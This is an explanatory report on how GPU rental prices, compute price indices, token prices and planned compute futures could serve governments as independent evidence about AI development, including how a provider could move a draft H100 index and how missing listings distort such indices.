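# Market Indicators of AI Compute and Training Data as Evidence for Governance

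## What market data could tell a government about AI, and when to trust it

Markets for the inputs to AI development regularly produce data such as chip rental prices, memory prices, company accounts, import records and electricity auction results. A government can use these data as evidence about AI that does not depend on what developers choose to disclose. Their reliability varies widely because different parties produce them, using different methods and for different reasons.

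Most of this evidence concerns compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI workloads, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons why governments look at compute rather than at data or algorithms: outsiders can detect the large, power-hungry facilities that training runs need, export controls and licences can keep particular parties from getting chips, and compute can be counted. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a total of 10^26 FLOP in training has become a common threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny.

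### Why governments might want outside evidence

According to the same work, governments until recently learnt of a new cutting-edge model only when its developer announced it or chose to notify them in advance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now provide for quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that large developers see in their internal use of AI. But the developers write these summaries, and regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist. A legal power to demand information also helps little if the regulator does not know whom to ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor emerging risks.

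*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but judges the incentives to mislead to be weak. Even if that is right, a regulator cannot tell whether a report is mistaken without something to compare it against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that assessors need access to non-public material because external information is often misleading and may miss serious risks. This is a strong objection to using external information to judge whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to using it to estimate how much hardware a company has, since suppliers, customs offices and power companies also hold records of that.

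The most direct use of market data is to check what developers say. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and took the discrepancy as a sign that the growth figures were exaggerated. A government could similarly compare a developer's account of its compute with chip purchases, leases and electricity use. The comparison would be coarse for now. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated with 90% confidence that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same rated speed as one H100.) With an estimate that wide, a government could detect a claim that was wrong by a factor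 of three but not one that was wrong by 20%.

Prices can help a government judge whether its export controls are restricting supply. If a control keeps chips out of a country, the chips that do get in should cost more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the international price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $600,000 and the reported price in China at $2.8 million. A gap that large suggests the chips are scarce in China, though it also means that at least some racks are getting through.

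Trade and financial records may give early notice of a build-up. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a surge in a region's GPU imports far beyond what its declared facilities need. They also list ways to evade such monitoring, including making chips locally, using older chips and buying through shell companies.

Finally, market data can help inspectors decide where to look. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to assess what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a similar use of data-centre suppliers' documents and open-source information to find hidden facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can rule out covert development if they can account for nearly all AI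 chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that this is easier when new chips come from few sources.

These uses require different standards of evidence. An indicator that is often wrong may still save inspectors time, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a company or a state of breaking a rule.

### How developers obtain compute

Compute is traded in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. A GPU running continuously supplies about 730 GPU-hours a month, which is the contract size in a planned futures market described in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The paper also gives a way to convert hours to FLOP, using a Chinese billing unit called the "degree of compute", which equals one hour at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. At that rated speed, a 10^26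 FLOP training run would take roughly 89 million GPU-hours. Real runs need more because chips run below their rated speed.

A developer can own its chips, reserve someone else's, or rent on demand. On-demand rental is by the hour, with no long commitment. A reserved contract has a fixed term, often a year or more, and a price that is usually negotiated in private. The sellers are hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and neoclouds (smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips). Most rentals run for six months or longer, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. The leading AI developers dominate the four- and five-year contracts, which are for clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts or more.

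Compute that a company owns and uses itself (in-house compute) has no rental price, which leaves a large gap in the price data. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But the company that owns compute is not always the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Epoch AI notes that Google divides its own between Google DeepMind, other internal purposes and cloud customers.

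Rental prices may also indicate the value of chips that nobody rents. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) argues that an owner who gets less value from a GPU-hour than the market rate, $2.40 for an H100 in its calculations, would do better to rent the chip out. On this view, the rental price measures the value of the last hour the owner keeps for itself. This holds only if the owner is able and willing to rent to others, possibly including competitors. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, for example, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. But an owner who keeps its chips for strategic reasons may value them far above the rental price, and market data would not reveal this.

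### Prices, indices and quantities

A posted price is what a seller advertises, whether or not anyone pays it. A transaction price is what a buyer or renter actually paid. The two can move separately. In October 2026, a Chinese provider raised its five-year quote for 128 H100 servers to 84,000 yuan per server per month. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported that no contract had closed at that point and that all 19 of the publication's compute indices stayed flat. For the United States in the same month, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction index of $2.74 per GPU-hour and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The article does not name the source of either figure and warns that the two are not directly comparable, so the 79-cent gap is at best a rough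 guide.

Providers tend to fix posted on-demand prices for long periods and let utilisation, the share of chips in use, rise and fall. They change the price only when utilisation moves too far, so SemiAnalysis considers utilisation the better short-run measure of demand in this part of the market. Transaction prices are also incomplete, because an hourly rate leaves out the cost to the renter of paying in advance. SemiAnalysis found that by mid-2026 some neoclouds asked for up to 100% of a one-year contract's value upfront.

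A price index is a single number calculated from many prices by stated rules. It becomes a reference price, or "benchmark" in financial law, when contracts use it to determine who pays whom. People who stand to gain or lose money from the index then have a reason to manipulate it, as banks did with the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR.

Finally, rent per GPU-hour is a price, which is different from a quantity such as the number of chips that manufacturers have shipped or that renters have in use.

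### Why a price rise has two possible meanings

Suppose that at a price of *p* dollars per GPU-hour, renters want 140 − 20*p* thousand GPUs and owners offer 40 + 30*p* thousand. The two sides match at $2, with 100,000 GPUs rented. Now let something change:

| What happens | Renters want (thousands) | Owners offer (thousands) | New price | GPUs rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows | 190 − 20*p* | 40 + 30*p* | $3 | 130,000 |
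| Supply shrinks | 140 − 20*p* | −10 + 30*p* | $3 | 80,000 |
| Half of each | 165 − 20*p* | 15 + 30*p* | $3 | 105,000 |

The price rises by half in every case, so an observer who sees only the price cannot tell an AI boom from a failed chip delivery. A government would respond to those very differently, and it can tell them apart by also looking at the quantity.

The market in early 2026 looked most like the bottom row. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise to demand, particularly from AI agents that carry out long tasks and from image and video generation. But it also describes tight supply. Memory prices had risen sharply, server makers had raised their prices by even more, and some operators had delayed or abandoned new clusters.

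Press coverage of later rent increases can easily emphasise either demand or supply and neglect the other. Several outlets drew on data from Ornn, a compute-trading platform. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* presented rising rents as a sign of strong demand for computing power. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported a 22% rise in H100 rents within a month and attributed it to a shortage of newer chips. Both may be right. If companies that cannot get a B200 turn to the H100, a shortage of one chip raises demand for the other. The explanation therefore depends on whether the question is about a single chip or about compute as a whole. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the figures do not show what caused the jump in demand or account for limits on hardware, data centres and power.

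Even an observer who has data on quantity as well as price may not know whose demand has grown. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examined cheap GPUs on the rental marketplace Vast.ai after people began using them to mine a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Utilisation rose from about 57% to 94% and the median price rose by 38%, which suggests that demand increased. To separate mining from AI, the study used H100 and H200 chips, which miners rented less, as a comparison group. Their prices rose by 15% over the same period. The difference of 23 percentage points is the estimated effect of mining, which an observer without the comparison might have attributed to AI. The estimate assumes that prices for the two groups would otherwise have moved together. Six months of stable prices beforehand support that assumption but cannot prove it.

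Quantity series also have problems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* builds its estimates from company accounts, disclosures and media reports, and most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, which is more than the difference between 130,000 and 80,000 GPUs in the example. When every chip is already in use, as SemiAnalysis found for on-demand capacity in early 2026, extra demand can raise the price without raising the number of GPUs rented. An observer then needs to know whether the installed stock has grown or shrunk.

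### Five questions for any indicator

Before relying on a market number, a government would need to ask:

1. Who produces the number?
2. From what inputs?
3. Could an interested party move it, and at what cost?
4. Can an outsider recompute it?
5. Which fact about AI does it bear on?

It matters who produced the data, because many of those who know this market also earn money in it. SemiAnalysis, for instance, sells data to investors and helps AI developers find GPUs to rent. The inputs also matter, because an outside estimate can rely on information from the developers it describes. Epoch AI bases its estimates of developers' compute partly on the power capacity they disclose, so a regulator who checked OpenAI's statements against Epoch's estimate would partly be checking them against OpenAI's own disclosures.

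Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to move a published number, such as by making a false report or posting a strategic price. Its cost depends on the data used to calculate the number. A seller with no chips available at an advertised rate can change that rate at almost no cost. Moving an average of completed rentals requires actual rentals, or a partner willing to fake them.

Recomputing figures from the underlying data guards against honest error as well as fraud. The Russian article and Asianet Newsable both cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which in turn cites Ornn, yet the Russian article puts the year's rise in H100 rents at 54% and Asianet puts it at 35%. The figures may differ partly because they use different baselines. The Russian article gives increases of 9% to 143% since January, while Asianet describes the same range as how far rents are above a normal depreciation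 path. Readers can't determine why the figures differ without the underlying series.

A rental price is evidence of how scarce rentable chips are, but not of who rents them or what they are used for. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

"Independent", "verifiable" and "hard to manipulate" mean different things, though discussions of market data often treat them as the same. A number is independent if its producer has no stake in its value. It is verifiable if outsiders can obtain the inputs and repeat the calculation. It is hard to manipulate if the people who supply its inputs cannot change it cheaply.

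GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* collects the prices posted by more than 35 cloud providers and lets anyone download the raw data, and its owner rents out no chips. One version of the page listed an H100 at $0.158 an hour, while SemiAnalysis reported $2.35 for one-year contracts. The lower figure appears to be the cheapest listing on the site. If so, a single provider can set it, by mistake or on purpose, and the website's independence doesn't prevent this. A median would be harder to distort, because one false entry among 36 listings can move it no further than a neighbouring price.

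The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has noticed the same weakness. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asks what would stop a provider from moving an index by changing its own posted rate. Indices of completed private contracts tend to be more expensive to distort, but outsiders cannot see the contracts. The CFTC also asks whether it should allow trading on prices whose underlying data it may be unable to observe or verify.

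## Price indices for renting AI chips

Several companies publish indices of the hourly price of renting an AI chip, and a government could draw conflicting conclusions from two of them. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% in a SemiAnalysis survey, while an hourly H100 index from the same company fell by about 1%. Both figures can be right because they cover different rentals and SemiAnalysis calculates them differently.

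### Who publishes the indices

Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index on Bloomberg's financial terminals in May 2025. According to its launch statement, the company used 3.5 million price points from rental platforms and adjusted them for differences in how providers configure the chip. The company's web page *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* also lists indices for five more chips, and separate hyperscaler and neocloud versions for the H100 and A100. Separate versions are useful because a change in the mix of providers could otherwise look like a change in price.

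dxFeed, which distributes the H100 and A100 indices on the Refinitiv data platform, describes the inputs as "transactional data". Silicon Data's launch statement makes a weaker claim, since a price point from a rental platform may be an advertised rate that nobody paid. The history of the index may also change. AI CERTs, a website that is not close to the company, reports that Silicon Data revised its method on 3 December 2025 and restated past values. If so, two researchers who downloaded the series a few weeks apart could have different prices for the same day, and a government would need to keep dated copies.

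WatersTechnology's *New GPU indexes to provide transparency into AI compute* names the trading firms DRW and Jump Trading as backers of Silicon Data, and Bank of America and Citi have since invested. These investors could profit from movements in Silicon Data's index if they trade the futures that CME Group (2026) planned to settle on it. This is a reason to ask how Silicon Data prevents them from influencing the calculation, though it is not evidence that they do.

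Ornn makes the strongest claim about its inputs. Ornn and Intercontinental Exchange describe Ornn's index as the first to use only "printed transactions", meaning completed and recorded trades (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Such an index would avoid the main weakness of posted prices. But to test the claim, an outsider would need to know where the trades took place, how many there were each day and whether the buyers and sellers were independent of each other. Ornn also has a commercial interest in the market it measures because, according to theCUBE, it operates a compute exchange that matches buyers with sellers.

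SemiAnalysis has two price series for H100 rentals. For its one-year contract index, it surveys more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers every month and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transaction data and rentals it arranges itself. Respondents lose nothing by answering falsely, but a handful of false answers would barely move those percentiles.

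SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that is a weighted mean of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers. Hyperscalers get the most weight, and no provider contributes more than one price an hour. For the H100, SemiAnalysis also blends in its survey results, phasing in each new survey gradually so that the index does not jump. It does not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

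Compute Desk supplies the indices for futures that the power exchange Nodal plans to list. Markets Media's *Nodal Exchange, Compute Desk to Launch Compute Futures* (2026) repeats the companies' description of these indices as "IOSCO-compliant", a reference to the International Organization of Securities Commissions' principles for reference prices. Compliance would be evidence about how Compute Desk runs its indices, but not about which rentals they cover. Compute Desk also has business on the trading side. Architect Financial Technologies (2026) announced a joint network with it that connects compute derivatives to the delivery of GPU capacity. Newer entrants include NativX, whose index adjusts for energy, according to Trading Technologies (2026).

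CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) contains the most detailed public rules for such an index. It names every data source and gives every formula, but the index is not yet in use. The table compares this index with the others whose inputs are at least partly known.

| Index | Inputs, as described by the publisher | Rentals covered | Access | Commercial interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
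| Silicon Data | Standardised prices from rental platforms | Hourly rates for six chips, including the H100, B200 and AMD's MI300X | Latest values on its website; Bloomberg; Refinitiv | Trading firms and banks own stakes |
| Ornn's index | Completed transactions | Spot rentals of chips including the H100, H200 and B200 | Ornn's data platform | Operates a compute exchange |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Monthly survey of over 100 market participants | One-year H100 contracts | Free; other terms and chips for subscribers | Arranges rentals |
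| SemiAnalysis, composite | Collected prices, plus the survey for the H100 | Mixed terms for the H100, A100 and B200 | Website; the H100 also on Bloomberg | Arranges rentals |
| CF Benchmarks | Posted prices from 15 providers | On-demand rental of one H100 | Draft | Intends the index for derivatives |

### How CF Benchmarks would calculate its index

According to its disclaimer, the CF Benchmarks guide dated 28 July 2026 is a draft for internal discussion that the company's oversight body has not approved, so its rules may change before anyone uses them. They are still worth examining in detail because they show how much a price index depends on choices that other publishers keep private.

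Every hour, CF Benchmarks would take these steps:

1. It collects on-demand H100 prices from 15 providers through their programming interfaces. Two of them are RunPod and the marketplace Vast.ai. The other 13, which include Lambda, Nebius and DigitalOcean, come through a platform called Shadeform. There are no hyperscalers on the panel. If CF Benchmarks cannot retrieve a price, it uses the last one for up to 24 hours.
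2. It converts each price to dollars per hour for a single H100 SXM (the version of the chip that the index covers) and removes duplicates. It ignores marketplace machines that the operator has not verified. Each remaining price is a "quote", and one provider can have many, for different regions, configurations or machines.
3. It averages each provider's quotes. If the average has changed by more than 33% since the last accepted value, it excludes the provider.
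4. It finds the median of the remaining providers' averages and excludes any provider more than 60% above or below it. An excluded provider can return when it is within 30% of the median.
5. If fewer than five providers are left, it republishes the previous value.
6. Otherwise, it gives every remaining quote an equal weight. If one provider has more than 25% of the quotes, CF Benchmarks reduces that provider's share to 25% and distributes the excess among the others in proportion to their number of quotes. The index is the weighted mean.

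This is equivalent to multiplying each provider's average price by its final share of the weight and adding the results. If a provider with share *s* charges the index price, raising its prices by a fraction *r* raises the index by a fraction *s* × *r*.

### What it costs to move the index

Suppose the index and the panel median are both $3.00, and a provider weighted at the 25% cap also charges $3.00 on average. The provider then raises all its posted prices by 30%, to an average of $3.90. The new prices are within the 33% limit on changes and the 60% limit on distance from the median, so CF Benchmarks accepts them. The index rises 7.5%, to 0.25 × $3.90 + 0.75 × $3.00 = $3.225, even though nobody has rented a GPU at $3.90.

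An hour later, the provider could raise its price again, from $3.90 to $4.80. This increase is only 23% and puts the price exactly 60% above the median, which the rules still allow. The index would then be $3.45, or 15% above where it started.

The provider loses business while it advertises the higher rate. If it has 50 idle H100s that customers would have rented at $3.00 an hour each, it gives up $150 an hour. It may also annoy regular customers, particularly if the higher rate applies to machines they are already using. But a provider with no free GPUs gives up no new rentals, and the draft does not require an advertised GPU to be available. This case is realistic, since SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100 capacity as sold out from February to April 2026.

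The provider could raise the index even more cheaply by changing a single quote, because CF Benchmarks applies its two price limits to provider averages and checks individual quotes only for basic errors, such as a negative number or the wrong unit. Suppose the provider has 40 quotes of $3.00 each and raises one of them to $39. Its average is now $3.90 and the index again rises by 7.5%, but the provider can still rent out almost everything at the market price.

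A provider can also end up with more than 25% of the weight, because CF Benchmarks applies the 25% cap only once and does not check the result. If five providers have 60, 24, 6, 5 and 5 quotes, the cap cuts the largest from 60% of the weight to 25%, and the other four share the excess. The provider with 24 quotes receives most of it and ends up with 45% of the weight. If that provider charged the index price and then raised its prices by 30%, the index would rise by 13.5%. A panel this uneven is an extreme case, though a marketplace that lists every machine separately could easily have far more quotes than an ordinary cloud company.

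The limits can exclude the sudden but genuine jumps that are normal for on-demand prices. A provider that raised its price from $3.00 to $4.20 would fail the 33% test and remain excluded until the median had risen to within 30% of its new price. If 11 of the 15 providers made such a jump in the same hour, only four would be left and the index would stay at its old value, so a government using it to watch for a sudden shortage would miss this one.

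Some of these problems have simple fixes. CF Benchmarks could screen individual quotes for extreme prices and reapply the cap until no provider exceeds it. It could also require evidence that a customer can rent the GPU at the posted price.

Publishing the median of provider averages, which CF Benchmarks already calculates for its checks, would help more. If 15 providers had averages five cents apart, with $3.00 in the middle, and the middle provider raised its price to $3.90, the median would move to the next price up, $3.05, a change of 1.7%. Several providers would have to act together to move it much further.

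Another option is to average over time. A false price that lasted one hour would move a 24-hour average by about 0.3%, so the provider would have to maintain it all day to move the average by the full 7.5%. CF Benchmarks decided against smoothing because it wants traders to be able to replicate the index for derivatives. A government that only wants to follow the market doesn't need to replicate the index, so it could average the hourly values itself.

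An index of completed rentals would be even harder to manipulate, unless two companies rented to each other and privately returned the money. Detecting this would require knowing who the parties were, which publishers of transaction indices usually have commercial reasons to keep confidential.

### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

SemiAnalysis's pricing table is the longest public record of H100 rental prices by contract term. All figures are in dollars per GPU-hour, and the ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

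| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | not given | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

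The widely quoted rise from $1.70 to $2.35 is the change between October and March in the midpoint of the one-year range. Before the rise, according to SemiAnalysis, most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, made compute cheaper. Instead, some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

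Prices of newer chips rose later and faster. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who follows Ornn's index, reported that the B200's price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. Its premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200's price also rose, from about $2.03 to $3.15. Tunguz connects the increases to the release of new AI models and notes that every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 prices. This is weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps, because developers release models so often that most price jumps will happen near a release.

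*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports, using Ornn's data, that the H100's price did not start rising until May. The H200's price rose sharply at the end of that month, fell by about a quarter, and then began to rise again, with further gains in October. Asianet Newsable reports increases since January of 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, while the Russian article gives 143% and 111%. Different baselines cannot fully explain the discrepancy. If the Russian figures were measured against a falling depreciation path, they should be larger than the plain price increases, but for these two chips they are smaller.

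Supply remained tight in the autumn. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a September review of cloud providers by SemiAnalysis, said that GPU supply had "gone to zero". In mid-October, EconoTimes reported the anonymous transaction index at $2.74 for the H100, up 4.6% from a month earlier but down 1.8% over the previous week.

The most recent figures are from around 21 November 2026, when Silicon Data listed the H100 at $3.10, the B200 at $6.94 and the six-year-old A100 at $1.64. October's $2.74 and November's $3.10 may come from different publishers with different methods, so the difference between them doesn't establish that rents rose by 13%.

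### Why the indices disagree

Much of the disagreement between indices in early 2026 comes from differences in rental length. In October 2025, customers who committed for a year got a large discount: the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's one-year range was 35% below the midpoint for on-demand rentals. As capacity ran out, providers no longer needed to offer a discount, and by March the one-year midpoint was only 10% below the last on-demand figure. Silicon Data (2026) likewise found that in April long contracts were hardly cheaper than on-demand rentals and sometimes cost more. The one-year index therefore reflected the loss of the discount, which an index of on-demand prices could not show.

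On-demand prices were also slow to react. Their range stayed the same from November to January, and then no chips were left to rent on demand. A provider that has sold out may leave its old price on its website, and an index can keep collecting it. SemiAnalysis observes that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. The one-year price was the better signal in this case for a government that wants early warning of a shortage, even though it appears only monthly.

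The flat composite is harder to explain, because it includes the survey that recorded the rise. Perhaps the survey has little weight, or falling prices elsewhere offset the rise. Nobody outside SemiAnalysis can tell without the weights.

The Russian article reports that H100 rents in Ornn's data fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis's one-year price rose by about a third. If the 23% is relative to a declining depreciation path, the actual fall was larger. Ornn may cover short rentals, in a part of the market that had not yet tightened, or it may have had too few trades for a stable price. Trade records with volumes would show which explanation is right. Until those are available, completed transactions are not necessarily a better guide to the wider market than a careful survey.

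Prices also depend on cancellation terms. "Spot" capacity is cheaper because the provider can take the machine back at any time. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a test in which a server with four H200s cost $18.37 an hour on demand and $9.19 as spot capacity, or $4.59 and $2.30 per GPU. An index that mixed spot and on-demand prices could move by tens of percent just because their proportions changed.

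Spot capacity is not always cheap. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a spot B200, roughly three to six times the prices in Ornn's B200 index in March and April. Gaps can be even wider when a tracker reports the cheapest listing on the market, as GPUTable did with its H100 at $0.158.

Some price series change because the set of chips they cover changes. AIMultiple publishes median posted on-demand prices for groups of chips. The median for the newest group, which contains the B200, B300, MI300X and RTX 5090, rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The RTX 5090 did not go on sale until January 2025, so the October 2024 median covers a different set of chips from the November 2026 one. The median for the group that includes the H100 and A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, but that group also includes much cheaper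 chips, and each chip counts equally.

Prices also differ by region. In October 2026, Shanghai Metals Market reported a five-year H100 quote equivalent to 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. A one-year quote earlier that month was about 4% higher, so long contracts in China still carried a small discount. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 three-year closed listing at 157,000* reports that its composite rose 0.24% on the day to 15.777 yuan, while all 19 benchmark quotes stayed the same. Either the composite depends on something other than those quotes, or one of these statements is wrong.

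### What happens when listings are missing

Indices can also be inaccurate without manipulation, because the software that collects prices sometimes fails to record them. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (Wong, 2026) tested the effect of missing prices by deleting some from a real dataset and comparing the resulting index with the original.

The data were asking prices on Vast.ai for five chips, including the H100 and A100, from February 2025 to March 2026. Wong sorted the listings for each chip into at most six groups by machine size and whether the machine was in a data centre. The original index for each day was the median of the group prices, if at least three groups had a price. Wong then removed prices at random, in complete outages lasting up to two weeks, or from particular groups, such as the cheapest. The main results come from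 190 days that Wong had not used to set any thresholds, with 200 or 500 repetitions of each test.

The type of data loss mattered more than the amount. When seven-day outages removed about 20% of the data, Wong could publish an index on 77% of days. The published values were exactly right by design, because days without an outage kept all their data. When Wong removed a similar share of prices, mainly from the cheapest groups, 86% of days still had an index, but its average error was 7.74 log points, or about 8%. A user would see an index on most days and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

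This second kind of failure could well happen in a real shortage. If customers rent the cheapest machines first and those listings disappear, the median of the remaining prices rises even if no seller has changed its price. The increase would still be a sign of scarcity, but its size would mean little.

Wong also compared ways to fill the gaps. Repeating the last published index value left the error from missing cheap groups almost unchanged, at 7.56 log points. Carrying forward each missing group's last price for up to seven days and then recalculating the median reduced it to 0.86. The second method uses more information, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows why publishers should keep the detailed prices behind an index. CF Benchmarks' draft rule is similar, carrying each quote forward for up to 24 hours. Carrying prices forward risks including machines that are no longer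 for rent.

With 20% of prices missing at random, smoothing with a seven-day median gave an average error of 4.66 log points, compared with 4.99 for publishing what was available. But the smoothed index's direction of change differed from the original index's 60% of the time, compared with 35% without smoothing. Wong also tried withholding the index when too few prices were visible. This made the errors slightly smaller, but so many days went unpublished that the combined score did not improve in any of the ten cases under Wong's main assumption about how heavily to penalize a missing day.

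When Wong replaced the median with a mean weighted by the number of GPUs in each group, the average error after random data losses fell from 5.31 to 2.13 log points. A median of six or fewer prices can jump when one of them disappears, while a weighted mean depends mostly on the large groups. A publisher may therefore have to choose between a median, which protects better against a dishonest seller, and a weighted mean, which protects better against a faulty data feed. The median jumps less in a panel with many providers, because neighbouring prices are closer together.

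Wong studied one marketplace, and the losses were artificial, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the 8% error from missing cheap listings is about as large as the 7.5% that one provider could add to the CF Benchmarks index. A government should be slow to act on a movement of that size in a posted-price index unless a contract survey or a measure of quantity shows the same thing.

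### Why token prices are a weaker measure

Some publishers also track the price of AI output. Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Ornn (2026) launched daily indices of what customers pay per million tokens for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with each model weighted by the volume sold. Silicon Data's token index covers more than 300 models and weights them by usage on services that route requests to many providers, so it may miss customers who buy directly from a developer.

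Token price indices can change sharply while hardware prices change much less. Silicon Data's token index fell 18% between 14 and 21 November 2026, from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens. None of the GPU indices on the same page moved by more than 7.6% over seven days.

A change in which models people use can produce such a drop by itself. If customers buy 10% of their tokens from a model that costs $5 per million and 90% from one that costs $0.30, the average price is $0.77 per million. If the expensive model's share falls to 7%, the average falls to about $0.63, also a drop of 18%, even though neither price nor the total number of tokens has changed. Silicon Data lists this kind of shift as a cause of movements in its index, along with changes in posted prices and in the set of models included.

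Token prices also depend on how many tokens a GPU produces in an hour. If better software doubles that number, a developer can halve its price while paying the same rent for its chips. In the H200 test that Tom's Hardware described, a call-centre consultancy ran a DeepSeek model on its rented server for $440.88 a day. DeepSeek's own service would have charged $184 to $223 for the same work. Most of the load was reprocessing old text, which the consultancy's server handled poorly and DeepSeek processes at a steep discount.

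List prices can be even further from what customers pay. The consultancy spent about $5,500 on Claude subscriptions in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculated that the tokens it used would have cost about $140,000 at Anthropic's list prices. An index of list prices would have overstated this customer's spending by a factor of about 25, and even an accurate record of its payments would have been weak evidence of what the chips cost to rent.

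## Compute futures and the US regulator's questions about manipulation

Several exchanges want to offer futures contracts that pay out according to GPU price indices. If they succeed, governments will be able to see what traders expect compute to cost months or years ahead. But futures give traders a reason to distort the indices, and concern about this has helped delay the first US contracts.

### How a compute future works

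A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. When a cash-settled contract ends, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a reference price, and nothing is delivered. CME Group's *Compute Futures* describes two such contracts, for the H100 and the B200. Each represents 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, and settles on a Silicon Data index of neoclouds' hourly prices for on-demand rental. CME plans to list a contract for every month up to 36 months ahead.

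Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s next June and buys 1,000 June contracts, each covering 730 GPU-hours, at $3.00 per GPU-hour. If the index settles at $3.10, each contract pays 730 × $0.10 = $73, and the developer receives $73,000. That covers its extra rent if its own rate also rose by ten cents. If the index settles at $2.90, the developer pays $73,000 on the futures and saves the same amount in rent. A neocloud that wants predictable income could sell the contracts.

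Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a hedge can fail to offset a renter's costs if the index does not follow the renter's own price. Between October 2025 and March 2026, for example, SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 price rose by $0.65 per GPU-hour, while its hourly composite fell by $0.04. A company that waited until March to sign a one-year contract for 1,000 GPUs would have paid about $475,000 more a month. If it had bought futures in October at the index's price at the time, and the index had moved like the composite, it would have lost another $29,000 for each month of GPU use covered by futures that settled in March.

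CME's futures would also give a government limited information, because they would show what traders expect on-demand rentals to cost, whereas the leading developers sign contracts of four or five years.

CME's competitors have chosen other indices. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) named Ornn as its index partner in a release of 19 May 2026, which is cited in the law-firm briefing *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026). Nodal plans to use Compute Desk's indices. In December, Compute Desk (2026) announced that cash-settled futures on four of its indices had begun trading on a venue in Cyprus run by the Perpetuals group. The venue is open only to professional traders who are members.

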